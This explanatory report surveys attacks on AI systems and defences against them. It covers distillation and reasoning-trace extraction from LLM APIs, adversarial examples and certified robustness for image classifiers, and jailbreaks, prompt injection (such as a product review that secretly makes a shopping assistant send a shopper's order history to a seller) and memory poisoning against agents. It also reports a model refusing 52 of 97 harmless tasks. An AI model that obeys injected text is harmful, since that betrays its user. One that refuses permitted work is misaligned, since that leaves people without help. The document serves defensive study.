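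Outsiders have also obtained the original reasoning traces. Snyk's *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* describes how a group led by the ELLIS Institute Tübingen found in August 2026 that the protected traces of most large providers could be recovered. In October, Townsend's *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (2026) reported another flaw, in how OpenAI shortened long conversations.

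### Finding the accounts

The simplest defence is to check who opens an account. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because distillers most often used these routes to set up false accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend looking for new accounts that immediately use everything their subscription allows, and for subscriptions with as much traffic as a whole company. These checks make a campaign more expensive, but the proxy services can pass the cost on to their customers. When Anthropic banned accounts in one network, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security.

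Providers therefore also try to identify the whole campaign. They group accounts that share payment details, network addresses or unusual prompts, and ban the group together. Unlike academic detectors that compare a batch of queries with normal traffic, this method can use everything the provider knows about its customers. OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and 日本時事新聞 reports that the number rose sharply in the summer. Either better detection or more attackers could explain the rise.

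A campaign can also spread across several providers. The agencies describe software that switches to another route when one provider blocks it, so each company may see only a fraction of the traffic. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities, and OpenAI shared its findings on the July campaign through the Frontier Model Forum. Sharing works best if it includes the resellers, who know which customer sent which request. Such sharing would also let more companies see what honest customers do.

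Distillers pay for their tokens, so a provider that blocks them loses revenue. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up what it calls meaningful revenue, on trillions of tokens, which is some evidence that the company believes its own accusations. A provider with weaker finances may prefer not to look closely for distillers, because blocking them would reduce its income.

### Altered answers

A provider can give a suspected distiller answers that make poor training data instead of banning it. The agencies recommend this and suggest that companies "subtly alter responses".

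*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to make a model's outputs less useful for distillation. The method uses a stand-in student model to estimate which tokens would most harm a model trained on them, then makes those tokens slightly more likely. In a talk of the same name, the speaker described a setting in which the teacher model still solved 80% of the problems, but the altered traces reduced the student's accuracy from 62% to about 45%. Most of the text looked reasonable, though computer code appeared in school problems about money. The speaker expected that a distiller could write filters to get around the defence.

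*The Distillation Game* tested students that adapt to such defences. On two sets of mathematics problems, these students recovered much more ability than a test with a passive student would suggest. A company that has spent heavily on a campaign would presumably adapt too, and the agencies report that Chinese companies use quality checks to detect countermeasures.

The harm to honest customers is harder to measure. A customer whom the provider blocks by mistake will complain, and the provider can correct the error, but a customer who receives subtly worse answers may never find out. If the retailer's traffic resembled a distillation campaign, its shoppers could get wrong information about returns while the retailer paid full price. Customers already have few ways to check which model answers them, and deliberate alterations would make those checks less reliable. A provider could reduce the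 risk by altering answers only for accounts it has strong grounds to ban, but banning those accounts would usually be enough.

### Protected reasoning

Providers have put most of their recent effort into hiding reasoning traces. OpenAI trained its newer models to refuse requests for their reasoning. Classifiers check inputs for extraction attempts and outputs for leaked reasoning. They also check what the model sends to outside tools, since an agent could leak reasoning there that doesn't appear in its answer. With GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, OpenAI tied each trace to the conversation that produced it. If a customer edits an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that came after it.

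OpenAI tested these defences using six AI models as attackers. The attackers were given only what an outside customer would see, and they adapted their approach to the replies. On average, they extracted the reasoning behind an earlier question in 54.0% of attacks on GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of attacks on GPT-6.2 Astra. For the reasoning behind the current question, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

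These are large improvements against attackers that adapt, but the model and the safeguards both changed between the two tests, so the figures don't show which measure helped most. OpenAI also chose the attackers and ran the test itself. Even at a 0.2% success rate, about 32 of the 16,000 prompts at the July peak would have succeeded if each had been a separate attack, compared with 8,640 at the earlier rate. The July attackers also used a method that OpenAI called new, which a test built around known methods might have missed.

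*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) cites early evidence from the company's own service that distillers now harvest 90 to 99% less data. Unlike OpenAI's test, this evidence covers real attackers, but Anthropic can count only the extraction it notices. The figure also doesn't cover distillers who settle for ordinary answers.

#### What it costs honest customers

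Many applications have good reasons to edit earlier messages, such as cutting a long tool result down to the useful part. With GPT-6.2 Astra, an edit makes the model discard its reasoning from after that point and work it out again. 日本時事新聞 reports that customers may pay more, wait longer and get worse answers. OpenAI advises developers to add to the history without changing it, or to use its own tool for shortening conversations.

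Anthropic's classifiers mistakenly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. OpenAI's November figures did not include an equivalent rate. A company that sends 200,000 legitimate requests a day to Anthropic would therefore lose fewer than 200 of them. Since 24 September Anthropic has charged for blocked requests, which discourages attackers from trying thousands of variations but means the company would also pay for requests blocked by mistake.

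The software developer O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects to hiding the traces at all, because customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to work out what an agent did. O'Shei concedes that traces are not always reliable but argues that they often give the first sign that an agent has stopped following orders. A summary might leave that sign out. The provider can still monitor the full text, so the objection is strongest for customers who run agents with access to important systems and don't want to depend on the provider to notice a problem.

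As a compromise, providers could show full traces only to customers who have proved their identity and agreed to an audit. This would help a bank more than a lone developer, and a distiller could still try to buy the traces from an approved customer.

### Theft, and what the law can do

Companies that object to distillation argue that it gives the copier the benefit of expensive research and training for the price of the requests. Anthropic and OpenAI also object on safety grounds, because a student model can learn how to find software flaws without learning when to refuse. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) fears that AI will soon speed up AI research, and that China would then gain more from each generation of US models its developers distil.

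Critics reply that nearly every AI developer uses distillation. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* calls distillation an industry standard and its use on closed models a grey area. Its author works on the open Olmo models, which were distilled from both open and closed models. The post also notes that NVIDIA's Nemotron models were distilled largely from Chinese models. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether xAI had ever distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk began his answer by saying that AI companies generally distil.

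Authors and publishers have a further reason to be sceptical, because AI companies trained on their work without permission. *distilling the arguments down* compares this with distillation and quotes a 404 Media headline from early 2025, "OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data OpenAI Stole From Us". The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it doesn't make the fraudulent accounts acceptable.

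Calling distillation "theft" combines two complaints that are better kept separate. Opening thousands of accounts under false names to get around a ban is deception, whatever the customer does with the answers. Learning from answers that someone has paid for is much closer to what other developers do. The model's owner loses only a commercial advantage, and whether the law should protect that advantage is a policy question.

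Existing law gives providers limited protection. US copyright does not cover machine-generated text that has no human author, so providers rely mainly on their terms of use. These are hard to enforce against a foreign company that bought access through a proxy.

OpenAI supports legislation that would let the US government identify and sanction foreign organisations that extract capabilities from American models. It also supports tighter export controls on chips. The White House science office had already accused organisations based mainly in China of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation campaigns in a memorandum of 23 April. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reported in July that officials were threatening sanctions. In the same article, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued that technology could also solve the problem.

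Sanctions could discourage a company that sells to American customers or needs American suppliers, but they would do little about a model whose weights are already public. Stricter technical controls take effect sooner, but the policy researcher Toner (2026) told the US Senate that companies have to balance them against easy access to their products. Identity checks, for example, may be as hard for a small business abroad to pass as for a distiller.

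Sanctions also require the government to name the right company and show what it did. The July campaign was attributed without published evidence, and most of the models on the DeepSeek list were released after the models they supposedly helped to train. An accused company could use both weaknesses to contest a penalty, even if it had distilled American models on a large scale.

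## Adversarial robustness and how it is measured

Someone may copy a model only to practise attacking it, like the fraudster who looks for an order that gets past a copy of the retailer's classifier. Such an order is an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered, often slightly, to cause a wrong output. Researchers have studied adversarial robustness, a model's resistance to such inputs, mostly in image classifiers, because they can make very small changes to an image and measure them exactly.

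### Robustness, accuracy and bad weather

To measure robustness, a researcher first decides which changes the attacker may make. A computer stores an image as a list of brightness values from 0 to 255. Under the ℓ∞ ("L-infinity") measure, the size of a change is the largest change to any single value. A limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 levels, which most people would hardly notice. The ℓ2 measure squares each change, adds the squares and takes the square root, so the attacker can change a few values a lot or many values a little.

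*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) distinguishes robustness from robust correctness. A model is robust at an input if its answer stays the same under every allowed change, and robustly correct if that answer is also right. For example, a fraud classifier that accepts every order is perfectly robust but catches no fraud. Benchmarks therefore report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still gets right under attack, alongside clean accuracy, the share it gets right on unaltered inputs.

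A model can do well on ordinary data and fail completely under attack. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, reports results for an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier correctly labelled 94.78% of clean images, 73.46% of images with simulated natural damage such as fog, and none of the images attacked within the 8/255 limit.

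Training a model to resist attacks doesn't necessarily help it in bad weather. On 1,000 images with heavy simulated fog, a model without this training scored 74.4%, while three models trained against attacks scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. The training does help, though, when results are averaged over all the types of image damage. A developer of a driving system would need to test separately for fog and for stickers designed to fool the model.

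Adversarial robustness does not make a model classify images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik and Sipper, 2026) tested four robust classifiers on images designed to make each one disagree with another model. The classifiers predicted individual people's choices 48.6 to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority view of other participants predicted the same choices 85.0 to 86.8% of the time.

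### Why small changes add up

Suppose a linear model multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results. An attacker raises every input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers every other input by 0.01. Each change adds only 0.001 to the score, but together they add

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.0.

If the model accepts anything above zero, a score of −0.5 becomes 0.5 and the answer flips. Changes of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by only about 0.03. A model can therefore be robust to random noise and still be easy to attack.

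In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that this effect is the main cause of adversarial examples. The shift grows with the number of inputs, even when the change to each input stays the same size. The retailer's fraud classifier has only a few features, but even a small CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 brightness values. In one experiment, a linear model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of altered ones. People could see the alterations but could still read the digits.

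Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a deep network by treating it as linear close to the image. They computed the gradient, which measures how a slight change in each input value affects the model's error, and moved every value by the same small amount in the direction that increased the error. This fast gradient sign method caused one network to misclassify 89.4% of digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

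The linear argument explains only part of what happens in deep networks. Many such networks divide the space of possible inputs into regions and behave linearly within each one. If the linear explanation were complete, an image and its altered version would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they did not, and that the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. Small changes can still add up, but the gradient at the original image does not reliably predict their total effect. Attacks that take many small steps and recompute the gradient each time are therefore stronger than single-step attacks.

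Goodfellow and colleagues also noted that a deep network, unlike a linear model, can in principle keep its output stable under small changes to any training example, but ordinary training doesn't require this. Vassilev and colleagues mention another possible explanation, which is that models rely on patterns that help classify ordinary images but don't match human perception.

### Adversarial training

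The obvious remedy is to train the model on attacked images with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed this as a min-max problem:

min over *θ* of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

- *x* is an input, such as a photograph, and *y* is its correct label. The average is over all the data the model might meet.
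- *δ* is the attacker's change, and *S* is the set of allowed changes, such as every change of up to 8 levels per value.
- *L* is the loss, a number that is higher when the model's answer is worse.
- *θ* stands for the model's weights.

The inner "max" represents the attacker, who looks for the allowed change that raises the loss the most. The developer solves the outer "min" by finding weights that keep this worst-case loss low. If the loss were low for every change in *S*, no allowed attack would work.

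In the linear example, the attacker's best change always costs the model exactly 1.0, so the developer can use smaller weights or aim for scores more than 1.0 away from zero. A deep network has no such formula. Mądry and colleagues searched for the worst change with projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start from a random allowed change to the image.
2. Compute the gradient and move each value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
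3. If the change now exceeds the limit, bring it back to the nearest allowed one.
4. Repeat from step 2, then train the model on the result.

Low loss under PGD does not prove that a model is robust, because a better attack might find a change to the image that raises the loss further. To search for such changes, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at different changes with very similar losses, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. Their CIFAR-10 model reached 46% accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried.

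Training on random noise does not protect a model as well as training on attacked inputs. In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, training on attacked digits cut the error under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on digits with random noise of the same maximum size left that error at 86 to 90%.

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because the developer has to attack the model throughout training. It also protects mainly against the kind of change in *S*. A network trained against ℓ∞ changes may still fail against changes that are small by another measure.

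### Randomised smoothing and its certificate

Randomised smoothing can give a guarantee for a particular image, which adversarial training cannot. The operator makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each and runs an ordinary classifier on them all. The system then returns the most common label.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change with an ℓ2 size below *R* can alter the winning label, where

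R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p_A is the probability that the classifier gives the winning label to a noisy copy, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1,

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

The proof works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one. In this example, a change of size 0.3 can reduce the winning label's share from 90% to no less than 75%, and the share can't fall to 50% until the change reaches 0.64. The proof assumes nothing about the underlying classifier, so it works for networks of any size. Formal verification, which analyses a network's calculations, is much harder to apply to large networks.

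A certified ℓ2 radius of 0.64, with brightness measured from 0 to 1, covers a change of about 163 levels to one value or about 5 levels to each of 1,000 values. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has over 150,000 values, and if an attacker changed them all equally, the radius would cover a change of less than half a level to each. The usual ℓ∞ test on such images allows changes of up to 4 levels per value, which can add up to an ℓ2 size of about 6.1, so the certificate doesn't cover most of the changes this test allows.

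The certificate also doesn't cover rotation, cropping or a sticker if the resulting change is larger than *R*. A certified label can still be wrong. The operator can't compute p_A and p_B exactly, so they estimate them from a limited number of noisy copies and use cautious bounds. This leaves a small chance, chosen in advance, that a certificate is false. More copies give tighter bounds but take more computing.

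Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a set of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes. Certified accuracy counts only images that the system labels correctly and can certify at the given radius.

| ℓ2 radius | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy | Noise (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

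Stronger noise makes larger certificates possible, but it also hides details that the classifier needs.

### How published defences failed

Most defences come without a proof of robustness, so researchers have to judge them by attacking them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine uncertified defences from papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading conference. Each defence's developers had claimed it withstood attackers who knew the model's weights.

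Seven of the nine defences relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. They left adversarial examples in place but made them harder to find by denying attacks a useful gradient to follow. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and partly defeated the other. Adversarial training did not rely on this effect, and Mądry and colleagues' method kept 47% accuracy.

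Suppose the retailer checks photos of returned shoes and rounds every brightness value to a multiple of 16, hoping to erase small hostile changes. Rounding makes the output change in jumps and stay flat between them, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives PGD no direction to move in. An attacker can get around this by running the full system to get its output, but leaving out the rounding when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but accurate enough to guide the attack over many steps. Against defences that alter images at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random alterations.

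Athalye and colleagues listed signs that a defence is only hiding its gradients:

- A one-step attack works better than an attack with many steps.
- An attacker who can't see the weights does better than one who can.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- A much larger allowed change doesn't make the attack more successful.
- Some images survive even when the attacker may change them without limit.

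The last sign is the easiest to understand. An attacker who can change an image without limit could replace a photo of a cat with one of a truck, so an attack that still fails must be badly designed.

These results made adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, the expected test of a new defence. Still, a later study defeated 13 more defences, according to Vassilev and colleagues. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that by early 2025, follow-up work had shown over thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective.

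Designing a new attack for every defence takes skilled work, and the results are hard to compare. RobustBench therefore tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The benchmark generally excludes defences that use randomness, have zero gradients or run a search loop on each input, because these often obstruct the attack without making the model more robust. It also invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks and aims to report the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

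An adaptive test can also confirm that a defence works. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes a defence that suppresses small variations inside a trained network, and its developers designed an attack against it. The attack reduced the measured benefit on a small CIFAR-10 model, but robust accuracy was still 55.26% with the strongest setting, compared with 51.56% without the defence. A better attack might reduce the gain further.

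AI agents can now do some of the work of breaking defences. In the AutoAdvExBench benchmark, an agent is given a defence's paper and code and must produce images that defeat it. In the later conference version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), a group of agents together broke 87% of defences rewritten as clean exercises and 37% of those in researchers' original code. Current models would probably do better than those 2025 models. Developers could use such agents to test a defence before release, but attackers can use them too.

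### Current standings

The table shows the most robust model that RobustBench lists for each test. The last column, from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), shows how much clean accuracy robust models lose on average compared with ordinary models of the same architecture. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Test and allowed change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Average loss of clean accuracy |
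|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 8.5 points |

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy has risen from Mądry and colleagues' 46% in 2017 to almost 74%. But the best model still loses 20 points of accuracy under attack, and the newest CIFAR-10 entries in Bunzel's July 2026 analysis date from 2024. Small differences in rank mean little, since RobustBench ranks a large MeanSparse model second at 73.10%, while Bunzel reports 75.28% for the same model, which would put it first.

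A model with 74% robust accuracy may also be less safe than it sounds. An attacker who knows the weights can make it fail on about 26 of every 100 images. If the attacker can choose among five photographs, and success on each is independent, the chance that at least one works is about 78%. The benchmark is good for comparing defences, but to estimate risk, an operator also needs to know how many attempts an attacker gets.

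How much less accurate a robust model is depends on which ordinary model it is compared with. On clean images, the best robust CIFAR-10 model is only about one percentage point less accurate than RobustBench's ordinary model, but nearly six points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier, which scores 99.5%. The robust model misclassifies 6.3% of clean images, more than 12 times the best ordinary classifier's 0.5%. Bunzel argues that researchers should report this loss of accuracy whenever they present a robust model. Comparing models with the same architecture is fairer, but Bunzel found exact matches for only 90 of the 186 robust models, and the last column of the table uses only those.

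### Transfer from a copied model

An attack developed on one model often works on another, even if the two have different architectures or training data, which researchers call transfer. Vassilev and colleagues report that separately trained models tend to learn similar boundaries between classes, so a change that pushes an image across one model's boundary may push it across another's.

Adversarial inputs can transfer from one model to another, so an attacker can use a copy of a model to prepare an attack on the original. The attacker computes gradients on the copy, where nobody limits or records the queries, and sends only the finished input to the real system. Microsoft's red team used this method in 2020 when it built a copy of an internal model to practise on. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers also evaded Proofpoint's email protection after training a stand-in for it.

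Keeping the weights secret partly protected the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues against adversarial attacks. The model failed on about 54% of test images when the attacker had the weights, and on about 36% when the attacks were transferred from other models. Both figures include images it would have misclassified without an attack. A thief who obtained the weight file could achieve the higher rate. Attacks built on an extracted copy would probably fall in between, depending on how faithfully the copy reproduced the original.

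Attackers without a copy of the model can alter an image, send it to the real system, see whether the answer or score changes, and try again. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, even if the system returns only a label. Limiting queries per customer would slow these attacks, but it wouldn't affect an attacker who had prepared the input on a copy.

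### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Critics of this research object that real attackers have easier methods, and the known incidents mostly support them. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification, which several US states used for unemployment benefits. People wore masks or presented deepfakes or pictures of someone else. According to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man later wore wigs to get fake driving licences past the service as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

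Vassilev and colleagues also describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and sent to human analysts. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation.

The phishing study can't show how rare sophisticated attacks are, because it covered only pages the detector was unsure about. A successful gradient attack can leave a model very confident in its wrong answer, as with the altered digits, where confidence was 97.6%. The detector would not have sent a page that fooled it this way to the analysts, so the sample over-represents clumsy attacks.

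Experiments show that computed attacks can work in the physical world. Researchers have printed spectacle frames that made face recognition systems miss the wearer or identify the wearer as someone else. Others made a classifier misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. To make such objects work from different distances and angles and in different light, an attacker optimises the design across many simulated views. These were research demonstrations, and Vassilev and colleagues cite no crime committed this way. Removing a stop sign is also a simpler way to make drivers miss it.

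The objection is therefore more about what developers should test first than about whether adversarial examples matter. Strong gradient attacks are still the best way to test a defence against small changes. A defence that withstands the strongest attack within a limit should also withstand weaker ones within it. But the benchmarks' limits exclude most of what the known attackers did, since a wig or a cropped logo changes many pixels by far more than 8 levels of brightness. A model at the top of RobustBench might still accept someone wearing the wig, so a company that checks faces should try masks, photographs and wigs before it pays for adversarial training.

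The retailer's fraud classifier has a similar weakness. It accepts any order under $100 from an old account, even if the billing and delivery addresses differ. A fraudster who learns this can place several $90 orders. Training the classifier to ignore tiny changes would not help, because it was built to accept orders like these. A rule that adds up recent orders for each card would help.

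## Robustness of language models and agents to hostile text

The fraud classifier accepts only a row of figures, but the retailer's assistant reads anything a shopper types or a product page contains, so an attacker can attack it in ordinary language. The two main attacks of this kind are jailbreaks and prompt injection.

### Who attacks and who is harmed

If a shopper asks the assistant how to make a nerve agent and words the request so that the model answers, the shopper has jailbroken the model. The shopper is the attacker, and the likely victims are strangers.

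In a prompt injection attack, instructions hidden in text make an assistant act against its user. For example, a seller might hide instructions in a product review. When a shopper asks the assistant to compare two pairs of shoes, it reads the review and sends her order history to the seller, who never used the chat window.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish jailbreaks, which override the wishes of the model's designer, from prompt injections, which override those of the user. Some researchers use "injection" more broadly. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, for example, call it direct prompt injection when the user types the hostile instructions and indirect when they arrive in outside content.

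The difference affects what a good defence should do. The assistant can refuse to answer the first shopper, and the retailer can close the account. The second shopper still wants her comparison, so the assistant should ignore the hidden instructions and finish the task.

### Why image certificates don't carry over to text

A certificate for an image classifier guarantees that no change below a certain size can alter the label. This requires an original image and an agreed way to measure the distance from it. Text has no agreed measure of distance. The number of changed words is a poor measure, because deleting "not" from "do not refund this order" reverses the meaning, while translating the whole sentence into French preserves it. Measuring the change in meaning would require another model, which an attacker might also fool.

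A researcher could still certify that a model withstands any change to three words, for example, but attackers don't have to stay within that limit. The seller can write a review as long as the site allows, and a jailbreaker doesn't need to stay close to any original text.

Attacks on language models are also harder to score than attacks on image classifiers. A classifier's label can be checked against the correct one, but someone has to judge whether a page of chemistry is dangerous. Researchers often use another model as the judge. Nasr and colleagues warn that such judges make exploitable mistakes, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand.

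Automated attacks are weaker on text than on images. One well-known method takes 500 rounds of 512 queries to optimise just 20 tokens, and people often do better by trial and error. Nasr and colleagues tested an automated search and human attackers on the same selection of defences. The search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the human attackers together succeeded in all of them. Surviving an automated attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier.

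### Why injection persists

As Zhou and colleagues point out, the system prompt, the shopper's question and the hostile review reach the model as one sequence of tokens, with nothing to enforce the boundaries between them. The model can't ignore every instruction in outside content, because a shopper may ask it to follow the steps on the returns page, which may tell customers to email their order number to a certain address. A hostile review could contain almost the same sentence with a different address. Many of the injections that worked for Nasr and colleagues had no obviously malicious wording, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a lot of harmless text.

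Attackers can also target the memory that some agents keep between conversations. Chu describes how a document from a routine web search can alter an agent's long-term memory and affect an unrelated task weeks later. In one attack that Chu cites, 98.2% of attempts to plant a false memory succeeded, even though the attacker could only send the agent ordinary queries. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey tests for attacks that carry over between sessions.

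### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Most developers had tested their defences on fixed sets of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, instead adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, as others had done with defences for image classifiers. They used automated methods and held an online competition with more than 500 participants. The table gives the share of test cases in which an automated attack succeeded.

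| Defence | What it does | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised warning to the prompt | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injection | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model against injection | 96% |
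| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter text with a separate detector | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from a secret test task | Bypassed every time |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The human attackers broke every defence they faced, although in earlier tests known attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign.

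These figures come from tests that assumed a determined attacker with plenty of computing power, who in some cases could see the detector's confidence score. The rates come from different benchmarks, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't prove it is the best of the twelve. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. Their results don't cover Constitutional Classifiers or CaMeL, which are among the strongest published examples of a classifier safeguard and a restrictive system design, respectively.

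### Training the model

A developer can train a model on examples of hostile text and reward it for refusing or ignoring the instructions in it. This adds no computation to each request. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for injection against agents, Meta-SecAlign was the only one of three added defences that measurably improved security. Its 96% failure rate under adaptive attack is compatible with this result, because a model can learn to resist common attacks and still fail against new ones. Nasr and colleagues compare this weakness to early work on images, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed.

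Newer training methods seem to make models more robust. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts seeking hacking help in its tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also found Astra more robust over long tasks, and credits new training techniques. Neither result measures how often Astra refuses legitimate security work.

Caution can make a model much less useful. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in a prompt injection benchmark. They suspect the model associated the test environment with attacks, so it might refuse less often in ordinary use.

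### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

Separate classifiers can check a conversation and block it when the model fails to refuse. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining the properties of household chemicals but forbids explaining how to purify restricted ones. A language model wrote example questions and answers for each category. The researchers varied these examples, for instance by translating them, and trained two classifiers on them. One checks the user's input, and the other rescores the answer after every token, so it can stop the answer before it is complete.

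Researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype of a protected model and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which works on nearly all questions in a subject. Someone without expertise would need many correct answers to make a weapon, so a jailbreak that works only once is less dangerous. In more than 3,000 estimated hours of attacks, no participant got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

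The prototype also refused many harmless requests. A later version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% without classifiers. It raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%, but raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. The study's 3,000 hours of testing by human attackers were on the prototype, not this more practical version.

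*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks that got past the older design because the question or the answer looked harmless by itself. The paper's "exchange" classifier reads the two together. To save computing, the final system first applies a probe, a simple formula that scores traffic using numbers the protected model has already calculated. Only the most suspicious 5.5% of traffic goes on to a full classifier.

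| System | Computing cost, with the older design as 100 | High-risk flaws found per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is very large, but the gain in robustness is less certain. Attackers found one high-risk flaw in the final system in about 198,000 attempts and 1,736 hours. At the rate for the version with two classifiers in sequence, the same number of attempts would have produced fewer than two flaws, so the difference could be luck. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system, but experts outside the bounty programme found some for the two-classifier version, with considerable effort and automated tools.

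Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025. But their own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the improvement seems to have come from something other than the new architecture.

A successful jailbreak can still make the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions under normal conditions, but only 32.3% and 49% under two jailbreaks that disguised the text. The difference between the two jailbreaks suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

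These classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they would not stop the retailer's assistant from revealing a neighbour's address. Broader coverage leads to more interruptions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards that also cover areas such as cybersecurity and pass blocked requests to a less capable model. They activate in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes for harmless requests. A session can contain many requests, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05%.

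### Designs that restrict what outside text can do

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, accepts that a model may believe a hostile review and prevents the review from choosing the agent's actions. Suppose a shopper asks the assistant to summarise the reviews of some shoes and email her the summary. As Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the design, it works in four steps:

1. A planning model sees only the shopper's request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the reviews, has them summarised and emails the result to the shopper.
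2. The system runs the program and fetches the reviews, which the planning model never sees.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the reviews and writes the summary.
4. Before each tool call, the system checks where the data came from and whether the retailer's rules allow it to go to that recipient.

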